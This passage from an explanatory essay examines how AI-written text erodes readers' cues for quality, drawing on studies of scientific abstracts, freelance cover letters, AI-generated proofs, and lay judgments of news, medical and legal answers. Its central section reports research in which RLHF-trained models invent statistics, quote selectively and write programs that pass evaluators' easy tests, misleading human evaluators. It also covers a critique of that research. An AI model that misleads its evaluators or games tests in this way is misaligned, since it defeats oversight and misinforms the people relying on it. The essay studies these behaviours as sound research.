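3. For each later abstract they estimated α, the share of its sentences that a model had altered. If P is the probability of a sentence under the human word frequencies and Q its probability under the model's, they chose the α that made the abstract's sentences most probable under the blend (1 − α)P + αQ.
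4. They classed a paper as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1. Abstracts above that level were more common from 2023 onwards than they had been in 2022.

On a sample of arXiv papers, α had a correlation of 0.64 with scores from the commercial detector GPTZero. That is respectable agreement, but it leaves plenty of room for error about any one paper. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), a commentary with the same title, argues that such a method suits statistics about large groups but not judgments of individual manuscripts.

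To measure style, the researchers reversed the sign of a standard readability score:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about −65, while one with 25 words and 2 syllables scores about −12. A higher score means the prose is harder to read, which is nearly the opposite of processing fluency. The researchers chose this score because earlier work had linked complex scientific writing to merit. They measured quality by whether the paper had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

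AI-assisted abstracts were more complex on average in all three repositories. Greater complexity was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The table shows how the odds of publication change with a 30-point rise in complexity, which an extra third of a syllable per word would produce. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, which have only three decimal places.

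| Repository | No sign of AI | AI-assisted | No sign of AI, allowing for month and field | AI-assisted, allowing for month and field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +13% | −24% | +6% | −6% |
| bioRxiv | +6% | −11% | +6% | −6% |
| SSRN | +27% | −14% | +20% | −9% |

The reversal on arXiv shrinks considerably when the comparison accounts for papers' posting dates and fields, so it is safer to conclude that complex prose stopped being a good sign in AI-assisted papers than that it became a strongly bad one. The researchers found the same reversal for syllables per word, clauses built on "-ing" verbs and promotional language. Sentence length made much less difference, so vocabulary accounts for most of the result.

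As a check, Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed about 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Ratings ran from 1 to 10. A 30-point rise in complexity went with a rating about 0.15 higher for papers with no sign of AI and about 0.09 lower for AI-assisted ones. These differences are small, but they are in the same directions as the earlier results, and a review score doesn't depend on how long a paper has had to find a publisher. The researchers identified the AI-assisted papers themselves after the reviews were in, and the scores can't be used to tell whether any reviewer had suspected a machine.

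The researchers state that they "do not provide causal identification". Authors chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit a model's text. The papers it flags may therefore come disproportionately from people who pasted in a model's output, and the most elaborate abstracts may be the ones their authors revised least. If so, complexity would be a sign of carelessness, and the reversal would apply less to people who use AI with care.

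Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. A paper posted in the spring of 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review before the data ended. Reviewers who disliked AI prose could have marked such papers down even if the research was good. The paper argues that complex machine prose often hides weak science, but its evidence of weakness is that reviewers rated these papers lower or journals didn't publish them, so on average the prose can't have hidden the weakness from reviewers very well. The models authors used up to June 2024 are also now several generations old.

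### What the reader loses by not knowing

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that readers can't tell the two kinds of paper apart. Suppose that half of all papers are sound, whoever writes them. Among human-written papers, 80 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones are polished. Among machine-written papers the figures are 95 and 90 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a polished paper is sound:

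P(sound | polished) = P(polished | sound) × P(sound) / P(polished)

For a human-written paper this is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. For a machine-written one it is 0.475 / 0.925, or about 0.51. A reader who faces an even mix of the two and can't tell them apart has to use the average rates, 87.5 and 60 per cent, and gets 0.59 for both.

| Papers | Sound ones that are polished | Unsound ones that are polished | Chance that a polished paper is sound | d′ of a reader who accepts only polished papers |
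|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Machine-written | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Even mix, source unknown | 87.5% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.90 |

This reader's miss rate is the share of unsound papers that are polished, and it doubles from 30 to 60 per cent when machine-written papers are added. The machine-written papers in the example are as likely to be sound as the human ones, but polish hardly distinguishes the sound ones from the unsound. People who write their own careful, polished papers are worse off, because readers now put the probability that a polished paper is sound at 0.59, down from 0.73. That probability would be 0.69 if machines wrote a tenth of the papers and 0.53 if they wrote nine-tenths.

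How much this harms the reader depends on how bad it is to accept an unsound paper. In this example, a reader judges 2,000 papers, half of them machine-written. Each sound paper the reader accepts earns one point, and each unsound paper accepted loses the number of points in the first column. The reader can judge only by polish and, when it is known, by source, and adopts whichever rule scores best.

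| Loss per unsound paper accepted | Reader knows the source | Reader doesn't know the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Accepts all polished papers: 275 points | Accepts all polished papers: 275 points |
| 1.2 points | Accepts polished human papers: 220 points | Accepts all polished papers: 155 points |
| 2 points | Accepts polished human papers: 100 points | Accepts nothing: 0 points |

Readers skimming for ideas lose nothing by not knowing the source if a bad paper harms them no more than a good one helps. When a bad paper would do more harm, readers who don't know the source can't use style to decide which papers to trust. In the last row, the reader rejects 400 sound, polished papers by people because the reader can't distinguish them from the machine-written ones. Knowing the source would let the reader accept those papers, but it would help very little in telling sound machine-written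 papers from unsound ones, since 0.51 is barely better than a coin toss.

### Cover letters

The job market is a second case, and it has a better measure of quality because employers rate the work after seeing it. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com and the 2.7 million applications for them between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application included a short written proposal. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes these proposals automatically, and employers could not see who had used it.

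A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood its goal. The other four were more generic: relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved applicants' chances as much as cutting their bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because applicants who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal, so even very little effort had been enough to make the proposals informative.

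By the spring of 2024 the same improvement in score was worth about $15. Proposals from the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the higher-scoring ones tended to take less time. Applicants who spent more time on their proposals were still more likely to do the job well, but a higher score no longer predicted this. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in it hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Nobody has observed these effects in real hiring.

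Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied internet marketing and PHP programming jobs on the same site from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the keywords a cover letter shared with the job post. Some of the PHP jobs are probably in Galdin and Silbert's sample too, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the applicant weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool, which suggests that employers recognised some of them, and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some of the letters in the second group probably came from ChatGPT, but people who had tailored their letters by hand presumably lost credit too, as the human authors do in the invented example.

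Employers who had hired on the site in the three months before the launch adjusted more than those who hadn't. The link weakened by about half for the first group and by just over a quarter for the second. Perhaps employers need some familiarity with the old letters to notice that the new ones are less informative.

### Whether polish was ever a fair test

Polished prose may never have been a strong sign of careful work. Before ChatGPT, employers in Galdin and Silbert's data rewarded tailoring, which was evidence that the applicant had thought about the particular job. They showed no significant preference for proposals that scored well on generic criteria, including grammar and tone. Kusumegi and colleagues likewise call precise scientific writing a "(very imperfect) proxy" for a team's care.

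It was also an unfair one, because writing polished English takes more effort for someone who learned it as a second language, however careful the research. If only half of these authors' sound papers were polished, a reader who rejected unpolished work would turn away the other half, compared with a fifth in the example above. Language models remove much of that disadvantage. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that after researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions began using AI, they posted between 43 and 89 per cent more papers than similar researchers who had not, depending on the repository. For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24 to 46 per cent. Names and employers are a crude guide to first language, but the difference is in the expected direction.

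So the end of this shortcut helps people whose good work used to look worse than it was. But readers still need some way to choose what to trust, and they have more to choose from. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will fall back on an author's reputation and university, which would undo much of the benefit to outsiders. They offer no data on whether this is happening in science. On Freelancer.com, though, Cui and colleagues found that the link between an applicant's reputation score and being contacted grew 22 per cent stronger after the AI tool arrived, while the link with job offers did not change significantly.

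A reputation score on that site reflects reviews of past jobs, so it is better evidence than the name of a university. But even skilled newcomers have no such record. A strong record is also weak evidence that the author checked the current draft, because it describes earlier work, perhaps done before the author used a language model at all.

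## What flaws in machine-written reasoning look like, and where they come from

Readers have to look for flaws themselves when neither a draft's polish nor its writer's reputation is much of a guide to its quality. Most people learned to do this by reading human writing, where a bad argument often comes with other signs of carelessness, such as a contradiction or a muddled sentence. Language models make many of the same mistakes as people, but often without those signs.

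### Wrong answers that people accepted

Some of the clearest examples come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on the training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. The researchers trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. They then paid people to judge whether each answer or program was right and explain why.

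The most familiar flaw in these answers is invented evidence. One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. The model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and supported it with quotations full of figures about what open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. One evaluator agreed with the model because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluator could have rejected the argument without looking anything up, since growth in a national economy is not income for publishers. The precise numbers may have distracted the evaluator from asking whether they were relevant.

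Genuine quotations can mislead too. One question was whether the Belphins, who govern the Earth in a story, were robots or an alien race. The right answer was robots. The model chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story about the Belphins coming from beyond the stars, and an evaluator thought that this "provides the evidence needed". Looking up those fragments would not have exposed the mistake, because they were in the story. To catch it, the evaluator would have had to find the parts that the model left out, which takes much longer than checking a quotation.

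Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. In one case, the output gave reasons for answer A and then for answer B, and the evaluator noticed. After RLHF, the output supported the same wrong answer from beginning to end, and the evaluator believed it. Contradiction is one of the few faults that readers can detect without knowing the subject, so a wrong argument is harder for them to catch when it is consistent.

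Other arguments looked logical but had one bad step. For example, the model was asked how hybrid journals differ from fully open-access ones. It answered that hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free to read, and therefore practise "green" open access. An evaluator found the logic reasonable. But green open access means authors put a free copy in an archive, and paying the journal to open the article is normally a form of "gold" open access. Wen and colleagues call the mistake a causal fallacy, though the faulty step is a wrong definition. The self-selection in the invented wellness report is a more typical causal fallacy.

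The programs show how an error can go unnoticed when the usual slips are missing. One task was to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The program written before RLHF looked up the banknotes of the two previous customers without checking that there had been two, and the evaluator spotted this easily. The program written after RLHF made that check but was still wrong. The evaluator found nothing suspicious in the code, and it passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

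### Why familiar checks miss these flaws

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they look for faults that are easy to see and take them as a sign of worse ones that are harder to see. This often works for human writing, because haste or ignorance can cause both kinds. But training a model on human ratings mainly removes the faults that raters notice, so its text can still have serious faults without the visible ones that would alert a reviewer.

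An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model produces 100 arguments with a serious flaw, and 60 of them also contain an obvious slip. A reviewer catches 90 per cent of the flawed arguments that have a slip and 20 per cent of those that don't. The reviewer misses 6 of the first group and 32 of the second, or 38 per cent overall. Further training then removes every slip and half of the serious flaws. Of the 50 flawed arguments left, the reviewer misses 40. The model now makes half as many serious errors, but the reviewer accepts 40 of them instead of 38, and the miss rate has risen to 80 per cent.

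In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people checking a program wrote 2.4 tests on average, all with simple inputs. The official collection had an average of 34 tests per problem. After RLHF, one wrong program passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. If the evaluator had drawn four tests at random from the official set, the program would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of passing them all (0.268⁴ ≈ 0.005). The evaluator's tests were evidently much easier than average, and the training had rewarded programs for passing easy tests.

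The programs from after RLHF were also harder to read. They had fewer functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. On one problem, the program from before RLHF passed 58.1 per cent of the official tests and was clear enough that the evaluator found a missing condition by reading it. The program from after RLHF passed only 32.6 per cent, but the evaluator struggled to understand it, wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed all three.

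### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing even when its developers don't intend it, an effect they call "unintended sophistry". They used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it.

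The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. Passing those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' later verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Passing the full set of tests, which was the standard for a correct program, had a lower correlation of 0.49 with their verdicts.

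The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to the questions. These evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and a passage of that length takes about fifteen minutes to read. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. All the evaluators knew that they were judging a model's output, but not whether it came from before or after RLHF. They earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers had also dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial round, including those who simply agreed with the model.

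Each evaluator gave a confidence level, and the researchers counted anything above 50 per cent as acceptance, so "not sure" counted as rejection. They calculated the miss rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which keeps the comparison fair.

| Task and reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
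| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate after RLHF. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds, up from 540), so they had not become lazier. Between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the task, made more errors after RLHF, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

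The errors in the last two columns, which include false alarms, suggest that the evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The higher miss rate alone can't show this, because it could mean only that they had become more trusting. When half the answers are right, the overall error rate is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and an error rate of 50 per cent means a d′ of zero. With the general reward model, about half the answers were right both before and after training. On that basis, d′ fell from roughly 0.5 to roughly 0.1, so after RLHF the evaluators could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

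These people knew that a machine had written the text, had the source, and earned more for being right. Readers who aren't told that a text is AI-written usually have none of these advantages, though they may have more than three minutes.

The researchers also trained a question-answering model that they rewarded only for choosing the right answer, and a programming model that they rewarded only for passing every official test. Both became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators much less than the models trained on imperfect rewards. In the question-answering task, evaluators more often said they were unsure, because this training had not made the explanations more convincing.

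### Faults in the training

In 2026 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code. After training, each of their copies of the question-answering model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers.

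The cause seemed to be that the model lacked most of the story it was answering questions about. During training, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. With most of the facts missing and little reward for accuracy, the model could improve its score mainly by becoming more persuasive.

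Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full stories. They also replaced the original model, Llama 2, with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They prompted Llama 3.1 to reason step by step before answering, and its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52 per cent to about 50.

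The change of model and prompt might have caused some of that improvement, so the researchers ran the new version again with the stories shortened or withheld as before. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full stories caused most of the improvement. With Llama 2, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but it did not fall in this run. The earlier decline therefore seems to have depended partly on the older model or its prompt.

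The critique covers less of the experiment than its title might suggest. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three versions. They did not retrain the version with the task-specific reward model, although that reward model also lacked the story. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code truncated 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read, but Chandna and colleagues did not train a new model to test this. Most importantly, they did not repeat the human study, so the miss rate with the stories restored is unknown.

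Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had limited the information deliberately, to reflect how people really supervise models. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this. A table in the appendix lists what the reward model received, but readers would have to notice that the story is missing from it.

The defence has some merit, because a rater who judges an answer about a long document without opening it is in much the same position as that reward model. Hiding most of the document from the model being trained is harder to defend, because a developer who wanted accurate answers would try to avoid that. Wen and colleagues presented their method as standard practice, but it wasn't standard for the question-answering task.

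The human results still hold for the arguments that people read. The evaluators had the whole story, although the models did not, and they accepted more wrong answers after the training. But normal RLHF might not produce such arguments. Chandna and colleagues accept that training a model to win human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people, and they point out that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The strength of that incentive under normal training is not established. Neither team used a model from 2026, and the critics' best result suggests that training may instead improve accuracy when a model can find the right answer and the reward depends on it.

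### Wrong proofs that looked right to experts

Mathematicians are much harder to fool, and they can usually agree eventually on whether a proof is right. In February 2026, 11 of them published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research that they had answered but whose answers they had not published. They posted encrypted copies of the answers online and gave anyone a week to try to solve the problems with an AI system. The results describe the systems of that month, and AI mathematics has advanced greatly since.

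The organisers had tried the questions on publicly available systems first. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that these systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, two of which were correct. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) discussed the best of these attempts alongside their own solutions in *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, to help specialists assess the answers others sent in.

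OpenAI posted ten proofs from an unreleased model on 14 February, as the organisers revealed the answers. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company believed six had a high chance of being correct. That same weekend, mathematicians were pointing out possible holes in at least one of the six. On 20 February, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had thought its proof for the second problem was probably right but now believed it was wrong, citing the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct.

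It took up to six days to expose a wrong proof, even though everyone knew that a machine had written it, the organisers had just published a correct answer and many specialists were looking. Someone who receives a flawed report at work has none of that help. OpenAI's staff had also consulted experts during the week, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Like RLHF, that kind of selection can favour proofs whose flaws are harder to find.

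Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems. Experts still disagreed about one of the proofs when the organisers were preparing a second round, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, described two kinds of error in the article: the models cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or buried a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Litt called the models "not very honest", though these mistakes don't require intent to deceive.

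Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that checking the proofs had turned out to be difficult. A language model can use mathematical vocabulary correctly and still get the argument wrong. Readers are inclined to assume that nobody who understood all the words would make such a mistake. That assumption is sensible for human mathematicians, because they learn how the ideas work during the years they spend learning the vocabulary.

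### How the flaws changed during 2026

In June 2026 Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran a second, more formal round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). They gave four AI systems ten new problems and had 30 specialists judge the 39 resulting solutions. The referees knew the solutions came from AI systems but not which system wrote each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor corrections.

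The referees often complained that the solutions explained the routine parts of an argument in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", or to papers that did not contain it. People who write proofs for specialists usually leave out the steps any specialist could fill in and explain the difficult ones at length. A reader who expects this may take a long, careful passage as a sign that the author has dealt with the hard part.

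Most of one submission was spent verifying an unnecessary condition in a proof of a false statement. Another was supposed to prove that √3 is a limit on the proportions of a certain kind of Möbius band, a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. The mathematician Richard Schwartz had already proved a similar theorem about paper bands, but he set this problem so that the theorem would not apply. The submission applied it anyway, which amounted to assuming most of what it was supposed to prove. The submission itself described the solution as only partial.

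Milder versions of the same fault appeared in proofs that passed. In one solution to the Möbius problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a smooth construction and credited it to Michael Sadowsky, whose version is less smooth than the solution claimed. The referees judged the mathematics sound because the reference was easy to correct. In 12 of the 39 solutions, they reported citations that were wrong or did not support the claim.

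Even the flawed proofs could be mostly right. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for proof-checking software, leaving out the system whose proofs had the most errors. The test's 13 flawed proofs contain 24 errors the referees identified, an average of fewer than two each. Solutions in the second round could be up to 12 pages long. If a 12-page proof has one error on each of two pages, a reader who checks three pages at random will miss both errors about 55 per cent of the time. A reader who goes straight to the hardest step would catch the gaps the June referees described, but not the mistakes in routine calculation Litt had warned about.

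By October the best systems had improved again. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten new problems correctly, and that ProofCouncil, an academic system built on it, answered nine. In June, OpenAI's earlier model had answered five and ProofCouncil's earlier system seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a "correct" answer could contain small errors that were easy to fix. In the October round, every solution from a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, contained major errors. How often readers meet plausible but wrong proofs therefore depends heavily on which model wrote the proofs they read.

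The organisers also began deducting points for bad enough answers, while no answer scored zero, so a system could do better by declining a problem than by submitting a wrong proof. Siege, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, according to figures in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). That is a low score, but referees had only two unsuccessful proofs to read. Most other tests still reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues found.

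Citations had also improved by October, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate ones. Seven of the ten were correct, so at least three correct proofs had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil got nine problems right, but about a third of its solutions received negative average marks for writing. A mathematician who took poor writing or careless references as a sign of bad mathematics would have rejected some of these correct proofs.

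## How well readers catch errors when they are not told the source

The referees who judged those proofs were specialists and knew that AI systems had written the proofs. People who read undisclosed AI text usually have neither advantage. In the experiments closest to their situation, participants read unlabelled text and said whether it was true, whether they trusted it or whether they would act on it, though they often knew that a machine had written some of the texts.

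### True and false news stories

In the news experiments by Loth and colleagues, people who knew that a machine might be the author judged the truth and origin of unlabelled fragments. *Interrupting the Chain* reports 2,438 judgements by 504 people. For the machine-written fragments, the results were:

| Machine-written fragment | Correct about truth | Correct about origin |
|---|---|---|
| True | 65.8% | 44.6% |
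| False | 75.1% | 58.6% |

People did better on false fragments than on true ones, whichever question they were answering. They may have judged origin better on false fragments because they assumed that machines write fake stories and people write true ones. A reader who assumes this will guess the origin of a machine-written story correctly after recognising it as false, but incorrectly after recognising it as true. The study didn't test this explanation.

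On these figures, readers missed about 25 per cent of the false machine-written fragments and wrongly rejected about 34 per cent of the true ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, close to the 1.03 of the imaginary trusting and suspicious readers. Participants took a median of 34 seconds per fragment. They correctly judged whether a fragment was true 74.1 per cent of the time when they were slower and 67.3 per cent when they were quicker. More careful people may have taken longer, so this doesn't prove that slowing a reader down would help.

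*Can Humans Tell?*, another 2026 paper by Loth and colleagues, seems to use much of the same data, although it looks like a separate study. It reports 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people and cites the same archived dataset. *JudgeGPT*, the page where the developer aloth publishes the survey software, describes that dataset as 2,438 judgements by 504 people. In *Can Humans Tell?*, a test comparing six models implies 2,355 judgements, which is more than the paper's total but matches the total in a six-model table in *Interrupting the Chain*. The participant count must also be wrong somewhere, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments would have produced at least 5,270 judgements.

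The overlap matters particularly for the finding that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged truth and origin more accurately. *Can Humans Tell?* reports correlations of 0.29 and 0.35, the same two numbers as an earlier paper based on only 154 people, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026). *Interrupting the Chain* found almost no link between familiarity and accuracy. The papers are best treated as one study with approximate results.

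Readers did much worse when the false stories were closer to the truth. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, had GPT-4o write false versions of ten articles from South African news outlets, with the same tone and length. In one, GPT-4o added anonymous insiders who attributed a police commissioner's corruption allegations to a personal grudge. The researchers asked 89 people to rate all 20 articles from 1, "definitely fake news", to 5, "definitely true news". It is unclear whether participants knew that a machine had written the false ones.

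Participants in the study by Schlippe and colleagues found the false versions of articles very slightly more believable than the true ones. The study reports that the average rating was 1.74 points from the ideal for true articles and 2.38 for false ones, which means the average ratings were 3.26 and 3.38. Schlippe and colleagues conclude that people were better at recognising true news, but someone who had answered 3 every time would have been closer to the ideal overall.

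Neither the 56 South Africans nor the other 33 participants rated the true articles higher than the false ones on average, so knowing the country wasn't enough. The South Africans relied more on their knowledge of the subject and gave both kinds of article higher ratings, while the others paid more attention to grammar and structure. A reader who knows that a dispute about police corruption is real still can't tell whether an anonymous insider commented on it. A journalist could have invented that comment just as easily, and the study had no false articles by people for comparison.

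### Medical answers

Medical advice is harder for most people to judge than news, and believing bad advice can do more damage. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. They had GPT-3 answer them, and four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate. The researchers classed 56 per cent of the answers as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low accuracy. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

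In the experiment that hid the source, 96 laypeople each read ten answers, drawn at random from 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy ones by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy ones by GPT-3. When the survey asked what they would do next, it told them to imagine that they had put the question to their own doctor. This makes it one of the closer approximations to undisclosed AI text. The preprint gives these results, with all but the first row on a scale from 1 to 5:

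| Reader's judgement | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| It is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| It is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| I would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

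Readers accepted 87 per cent of the low-accuracy answers as valid and rejected 5 per cent of the high-accuracy ones. If every low-accuracy answer counts as flawed, that 87 per cent is the miss rate, and d′ was about 0.5. Readers said they would follow low-accuracy advice about as readily as the doctors' advice, and the differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant. They were stating intentions about someone else's symptoms, and might be more careful with their own.

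An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians said it might be accurate and the fourth said it was. Those physicians also knew that GPT-3 had written the answers, and in a separate comparison, physicians who knew the source marked GPT-3 down. The low-accuracy group may therefore include some acceptable answers, so 87 per cent isn't a precise measure of how often readers missed serious errors.

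One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A layperson would struggle to fault that answer because it sounds suitably cautious.

The doctors also seem to have typed some of their answers in a hurry. One answer, about taping fingers to prevent injury, contained several misspellings. Readers rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for GPT-3's. Readers may have trusted the doctors less partly because their writing was less clear, regardless of how good their medical advice was.

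### Legal advice

The legal study, *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), also found that readers preferred the machine's advice when they didn't know which advice came from the machine. Three lawyers and ChatGPT-4o each answered questions about traffic, planning or property law in the United Kingdom. Laypeople then read nine answers by lawyers and nine by ChatGPT, and rated how confident they would feel acting on each, from 1 to 9. The instructions said that lawyers had written some of the advice and a language model the rest.

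Fifty people who saw no labels gave ChatGPT's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Readers slightly preferred ChatGPT's advice but were willing to act on both. Another 110 people, asked to identify the source, did only slightly better than chance.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was right, so ChatGPT may have deserved its higher ratings, but two of their published examples give reason to doubt this. One person wrote that the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT recommended complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special rules apply, as in a conservation area. Nothing in ChatGPT's answer would have led a layperson to ask whether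 the fence needed permission.

In the other example, someone asked about an alleged offence under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer questioned the name, worked out that the notice probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and gave different advice. Many readers would probably have taken the familiar name in ChatGPT's answer as a sign that ChatGPT had understood the question.

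It's not obvious why people preferred the machine's advice in both studies. ChatGPT's legal answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so length can't be the reason there. They also scored as harder to read, whereas readers in the medical study found GPT-3's answers easier to understand. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken complexity for quality, or that ChatGPT sounded more certain than lawyers, who tend to hedge because they can be sued for negligence. Their experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

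### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) directly varied the length of a language model's answers and how confidently they were worded. A model's calculations assign a probability to each answer, but users normally see only the words, and the model can write "the answer is A" whether that probability is 95 per cent or 46 per cent. The study compared these hidden probabilities with readers' estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. All 301 participants knew that they were judging a language model.

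The researchers measured two things. The first was whether people's confidence matched the share of answers that were right. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in group m − share correct in group m|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N the total. Suppose a reader gives 20 answers a 90 per cent chance of being right and 12 of them are. The reader gives another 20 a 60 per cent chance and 11 are right. The reader is off by 30 percentage points on the first group and 5 on the second, so the calibration error is 17.5 points.

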